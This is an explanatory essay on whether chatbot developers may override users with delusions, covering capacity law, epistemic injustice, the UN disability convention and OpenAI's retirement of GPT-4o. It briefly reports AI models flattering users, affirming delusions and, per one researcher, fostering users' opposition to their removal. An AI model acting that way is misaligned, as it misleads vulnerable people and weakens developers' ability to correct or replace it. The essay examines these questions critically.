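| Ignores his rating in training | Nothing he would notice |
| Trains the model not to affirm delusions | The chatbot disagrees with him, as it would with anyone who wrote the same thing |
| Changes the conversation because software flagged him | He gets different answers because of a guess about his mind |
| Restricts his account or reports him | He loses the service or his privacy, and possibly his liberty |

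Training the model affects far more people than changing one flagged user's conversation, but it ranks lower because it affects each person less and doesn't require anyone to judge who is ill.

### Soft and hard paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent and only for their own good. Discarding a user's rating barely fits this definition, because the user can still do everything he could do before, and the main beneficiaries are other people, who would otherwise get worse answers from a chatbot trained on his approval.

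The other three acts can be paternalistic, and philosophers divide paternalism into soft and hard. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, she must let him. A hard paternalist believes it is sometimes right to stop him even then. The philosopher Joel Feinberg took the soft position. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he thought preventing harm to oneself could justify a criminal ban only if the conduct was "less than substantially voluntary".

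A delusion is like not knowing the bridge is unsafe, except that a warning may not help. The woman who believes her neighbours and employer are watching her can fully understand an ordinary explanation for the van and still not believe it. A soft paternalist therefore has to ask both whether she has the information and whether illness prevents her from using it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. A weak paternalist would restrain someone who jumps from a window believing he will float, but not someone who jumps because he values spontaneity. If a man puts his savings into an invention because he is certain it can't fail, he is wrong about a fact. If he knows that most inventions fail and would still rather take the risk than keep his job, a weak paternalist would leave him alone. The distinction is hard to apply in mania,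 which can change a person's beliefs and values together.

### Decision-making capacity

The law in England and Wales has a test for whether someone can make a choice. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable, at that time, to do any one of four things:

- understand the relevant information;
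- retain it;
- use or weigh it;
- communicate a decision.

Cardiff University's *Mental capacity* explains that people are presumed able to decide for themselves. Nobody may infer incapacity merely from a diagnosis, or from behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. The test also applies to one decision at a time. A manic man may be unable to weigh the risk to his savings but able to choose a flat, and he may be able to decide about his savings a month later.

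Insight, meaning a patient's recognition that he is ill, is different from the capacity to decide about treatment. Owen, David and colleagues (2009), in *Mental capacity, diagnosis and insight in psychiatric in-patients*, measured both in 200 people within days of their admission to three wards at the Maudsley Hospital in London. A researcher explained the main treatment, either medication or the hospital stay itself, and judged whether the patient could decide about it. The study found that 115 patients could not, including 22 of the 23 with mania and 69 of the 93 with schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder. About a quarter of the patients with psychosis could therefore make this decision.

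Insight and capacity overlapped strongly. Given one patient with psychosis who had capacity and one who lacked it, the first would have had the higher insight score about 92% of the time. The best cut-off on the insight scale would still have misclassified 13–17% of patients with capacity and a similar share of those without it. The same researcher appears to have made both assessments, which may have increased the overlap. Owen and colleagues do not advocate using the insight score to test capacity, but they suggest the scale's three questions about recognising symptoms might help clinicians.

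One patient had insight without capacity. She attributed her low mood to depression, which earned full marks on that question, but she experienced the depression as guilt and punishment, so treating it made no sense to her. A patient can also have capacity without insight. For example, a man might deny that he has schizophrenia but understand what his tablets do, weigh the side effects and agree to take them because they help him sleep.

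Hospital records also show that a diagnosis is a poor substitute for an assessment of capacity. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* covers admissions in which staff had documented one, presumably often because they doubted the patient's capacity. They judged that the patient had capacity in 33% of those admissions for schizophrenia and 31% of those for bipolar disorder. Capacity can also improve with help. According to *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients*, people with psychosis made better treatment decisions when clinicians simplified the information or shared the decision with them. A chatbot could likewise restate a risk in plain words before anyone concludes that the user can't weigh it.

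Courts sometimes blur insight with mental capacity. *Insight Under Scrutiny in the Court of Protection* (Gurbai, Fitton and Martin, 2020) examined 412 published judgments from the court that rules on disputed capacity. The Mental Capacity Act never mentions insight, but 53 of the judgments discussed a patient's insight, and it was sometimes decisive. None of the 53 defined the term or referred to a rating scale. Gurbai and colleagues also describe a dispute among legal scholars, in which Kress argues that the law should give lack of insight a formal role because it removes knowledge essential to an autonomous decision. Freckelton replies that relying on it brings in criteria that legislators never approved and can put prejudice into practice.

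A rating's reliability is separate from the user's insight and capacity. People who don't know they are ill can still judge a recipe well, and a healthy person can praise a false answer. A developer with good reason to doubt a rating is therefore justified in ignoring it, without having to show that the user lacks insight or capacity.

Restricting or reporting a user requires much stronger justification. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects people who provide care or treatment, not companies that run general-purpose chatbots, but its conditions are a useful comparison. Carers must take reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacks capacity. They may restrain someone only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. A company that has only a user's messages would struggle to establish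 whether the user lacks capacity. Since most flags from even an accurate detector would be wrong, a flag alone would rarely be enough for a reasonable belief that restriction is necessary.

### When unusual beliefs are true, or merely unusual

Opponents of overriding users can point to people whom psychiatrists wrongly disbelieved. Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017), in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, describe a young man on a ward in Munich who said he was related to the Soviet leader of the time. The consultant took this for a grandiose delusion, but it was true. In another case, workmen found smoke damage in the house of a former nun, who explained that she had burned incense for years to drive away evil spirits. Doctors detained her, but a tribunal ended the detention after finding that her beliefs were compatible with her faith and that there was no evidence of psychosis.

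Political beliefs can also be wrongly treated as symptoms. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed some dissidents with schizophrenia and confined them to hospital. A chatbot company could cause a milder version of this without intending to, because software that treats talk of state surveillance as a symptom would flag people whom a state really is watching.

Such mistakes may affect some groups more than others. At the Maudsley, the researcher judged that 34 of 40 Black African patients (85%) lacked capacity, compared with 45 of 106 White European patients (42%). Differences in diagnosis, substance misuse and self-harm explained much of this gap. The remaining difference was not statistically significant but could still be important, and Owen and colleagues could not tell whether it came from the interviewer, the test, other differences between the patients or a real difference in capacity. A model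 trained to imitate clinicians' judgements could learn any bias they contain.

### Disbelief as an injustice

Being disbelieved can wrong a person even if nothing else happens to them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this epistemic injustice, a harm done to someone as a person who knows things. In her example, a white police officer stops a Black driver and, out of prejudice, doesn't believe the driver owns the car. Crichton and colleagues argue that people with mental disorders are especially vulnerable to being disbelieved in this way. Patients learn that mentioning a symptom may lead to detention, so they stop mentioning it. Crichton and colleagues recommend that doctors accept what patients report about their own desires and beliefs unless there is good reason not to.

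Kious, Lewis and Kim argue in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist* (2023) that psychiatrists already have a duty to regard patients as trustworthy except in special circumstances. According to Radoilska and Foreman's reply, *Epistemic justice is both a legitimate and an integral goal of psychiatry* (2023), they also claim that the concept of epistemic injustice adds little to existing professional standards and that applying it would harm patients, which the reply disputes. Whoever is right about psychiatrists, the defence is weaker for chatbot developers, who have no comparable professional duty.

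*Antipsychotic Discontinuation through the Lens of Epistemic Injustice* criticizes the disbelief that patients face, but it accepts that delusions can make some of what a person says unreliable and locates the injustice in unjustified doubt. The developer's reason for doubting a rating therefore matters. A developer that discarded every rating from users with schizophrenia, including their ratings of recipes, would be acting on a stereotype. Discarding a thumbs-up because the answer called a parked van proof of a plot is a judgment about the answer, so the developer should discard a healthy person's approval of that answer too.

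A chatbot can also take a person seriously without affirming their belief. *Threats to epistemic agency in young people with unusual experiences and beliefs* argues that doctors can engage with an unusual belief without endorsing it, and that patients suffer when doctors avoid their questions. A chatbot that changed the subject whenever a user mentioned surveillance wouldn't confirm the user's belief, but it would repeat the doctors' mistake. It could instead ask the woman what she has noticed, acknowledge that she is frightened, and explain why the van doesn't show that her neighbours are spying on her.

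### Legal capacity under the UN disability convention

A more radical objection is that capacity tests should not be used at all. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets Article 12 of the convention it oversees. It distinguishes mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills, from legal capacity, the ability to hold rights and exercise them, for example by signing a contract. In the committee's view, poor decision-making skills never justify taking away legal capacity.

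The committee objects to tests of whether someone can understand and weigh information, on the grounds that authorities apply them in a discriminatory way to disabled people and that they rely on the assumption that an assessor can know how another person's mind works. It wants governments to replace decisions made in a person's "best interests" with support for their own will and preferences. If nobody can establish these after significant effort, the committee says others should act on the best interpretation of them. It also says protection must respect "the right to take risks and make mistakes". The committee was still recommending this approach to governments in 2025, according to the International Disability Alliance (2025).

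*Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act* concludes that the English law does not meet the committee's standard, even though it requires decision-makers to consider the person's wishes. *Mental health law and the UN Convention on the rights of persons* defends a middle position. It agrees that existing mental health laws discriminate unfairly, but doubts that many people would want the state never to protect someone who is clearly unable to make a crucial treatment decision. It proposes a test of impaired decision-making that does not single out disability and applies only after support has failed. Even then, the patient's perspective would be paramount.

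The committee's interpretation doesn't count against ignoring a rating or declining to confirm a delusion, because neither stops the user from signing contracts, spending money or refusing treatment. Reporting someone to the authorities, which could lead to forced treatment, is much closer to what the committee condemns. The committee's doubt about reading other people's minds applies even more to software that has only a transcript.

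### Companies acting as clinicians

A psychiatrist who detains a patient has met them, has professional duties towards them and may have to defend the decision before a tribunal, as the former nun's doctors did. If a chatbot company restricts a user, that user may never learn why or find anyone to appeal to.

The company also has its own interests to protect. By February 2026, OpenAI faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to an AI-generated summary, the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). The risk of being sued gives a company good reason to stop its chatbot from confirming delusions, but also a reason to restrict anyone who looks risky, since a healthy user who loses a conversation is unlikely to sue. Restricting someone to avoid a lawsuit isn't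 paternalism, because the company isn't trying to benefit the user and may never check whether the user is better off.

This objection is strongest against restricting and reporting, and weakest against ignoring ratings, which gives the company no power over anyone. A company could partly answer the objection by telling users what it has done, letting them appeal to a person outside the team that made the decision, and publishing how often those appeals succeed.

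### Approval also shapes the user

Relying entirely on users' approval would also interfere with users. Training on approval produces a chatbot that is good at being liked, and such a chatbot can change what people believe and want in ways they never agreed to, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy material. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal.

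Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented, make a similar argument. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so it can't avoid influencing what people eat. A chatbot likewise has to answer a man who says he is a prophet, and any answer may influence him. Someone who holds the UN committee's view has a further reason to worry about flattery, because the committee wants people protected from undue influence, including deception and manipulation.

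The argument shows that relying on approval is not neutral, but it doesn't show that the developer's preferred influence is better. It can also be used to dismiss any complaint. If a developer treats users' objections to a change as only an effect of the old model, nothing those users say can count against the developer. Psychiatric patients face the same problem when a doctor treats disagreement as proof of poor insight. A company that explains objections this way should have evidence besides the protest itself, such as data on whether the same users still want the old model back after two months with another.

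### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o is a test case for these positions. The company withdrew the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but restored it for paying users within days after they protested. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would retire the model on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026), and it did so despite renewed protests.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Many writers also objected to losing the choice. One compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they may not represent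 everyone who used the model.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examined 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Users wrote about their relationships with the model, and also questioned whether its successors were adequate replacements and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable. Customers make such complaints about many products, and neither study assessed whether anyone was ill.

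There is no reason to think that most of these users were psychotic. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of all ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, about 70 of the roughly 100,000 people still using GPT-4o each day would show such signs in a week. Even at 20 times that rate, nearly 99% would not. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026), the psychiatrist Andrew Gerber said the attachment did not surprise him, since people also grow attached to cars and houses. The psychologist Stephanie Johnson thought that some socially isolated or neurodivergent users might benefit from practising conversation with a friendly chatbot, and that some would grieve for it as they would for a friend.

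A soft paternalist could not justify taking GPT-4o away from these users for their own good, because nothing suggests that their choice was uninformed or involuntary. A hard paternalist could do so only with evidence that it was harming them, and a preference for a warm chatbot is not evidence of harm. The capacity test also gives no grounds for overriding their choice, because the law presumes that adults can decide for themselves and nobody had assessed these users.

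However, OpenAI did not claim to be protecting these users when it retired GPT-4o. Its stated reasons were that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had missed, and that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used. It also described "treating adults like adults" as a principle. The lawsuits may also have influenced the decision, but OpenAI did not mention them in its announcement.

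Going by those stated reasons, the retirement was an ordinary business decision and did not override anyone's judgement of their own good. Companies may stop offering a product that some customers love. Users could still fairly complain that OpenAI gave only about two weeks' notice to people who had built work or daily routines around the model. Older versions remained available to software developers, but Wu notes that four days after the retirement, OpenAI withdrew the version closest to the one in ChatGPT.

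If OpenAI's reason for retiring GPT-4o had been to protect vulnerable users, the best defence of the decision would have been product safety. A manufacturer can recall a heater that sometimes catches fire without claiming that its other customers are incompetent. But a recall needs evidence that the product is dangerous and that a smaller repair won't do, and OpenAI published evidence of neither when it retired the model.

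OpenAI's earlier practice of switching models was a clearer case of overriding users, because it changed an individual's conversation against their explicit choice. In September 2025, Nick Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through, whichever model the user had selected. The subject of the conversation triggered the switch, so it could affect a grieving widow as easily as a man with delusions. A soft paternalist might accept a brief switch in an emergency, but would want the chatbot to tell the widow and let her switch back.

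### Whether one rule can apply to everyone

Philosophers call paternalism impure when a rule restricts more people than it protects. Training a chatbot not to affirm delusions is impure in this sense, because the model follows the rule with every user. One advantage of a universal rule is that nobody has to be detected or labelled as ill. Another is that it treats ill and healthy people alike, which avoids the discrimination that the UN committee objects to.

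Overriding users' verdicts also burdens healthy people. If 0.07% of users benefit from a rule, each of them must gain more than about 1,400 times what each other user loses for the rule to do more good than harm. A rule against confirming that strangers are plotting against the user can easily pass this test, because a healthy person loses almost nothing when a chatbot declines to invent a conspiracy, and may appreciate the honesty. A limit on messages after midnight would probably fail, since it would inconvenience nurses on night shifts. A ban on discussing surveillance would fail too, because journalists, novelists and people who are being stalked need to discuss it.

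Weighing gains and losses won't satisfy followers of Immanuel Kant, who object to overriding a competent adult's choice however large the benefit to others. An alternative is to ask what people would agree to if they knew the relevant facts, including that they might become ill themselves. Most people can't know whether they will ever have a first episode of psychosis, so many could accept a chatbot that won't confirm a delusion as a precaution. Fewer would agree to let a company report them to the police because software flagged them.

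By either standard, a rule made for people who lack insight may apply to everyone if healthy users would accept it or hardly notice it. Ignoring unreliable ratings and training a model not to affirm delusions can both meet this condition. More intrusive measures should be limited to users who chose them while well, for example in an advance statement, and to emergencies in which a trained person has reviewed the case.

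A universal rule can look neutral and still burden some people more than others, so its wording matters. If a chatbot had to dispute every supernatural claim, the burden would fall mostly on religious users. A narrower rule would let it discuss with the former nun why people burn incense against evil spirits, but not let it tell her that the spirits had singled her out.
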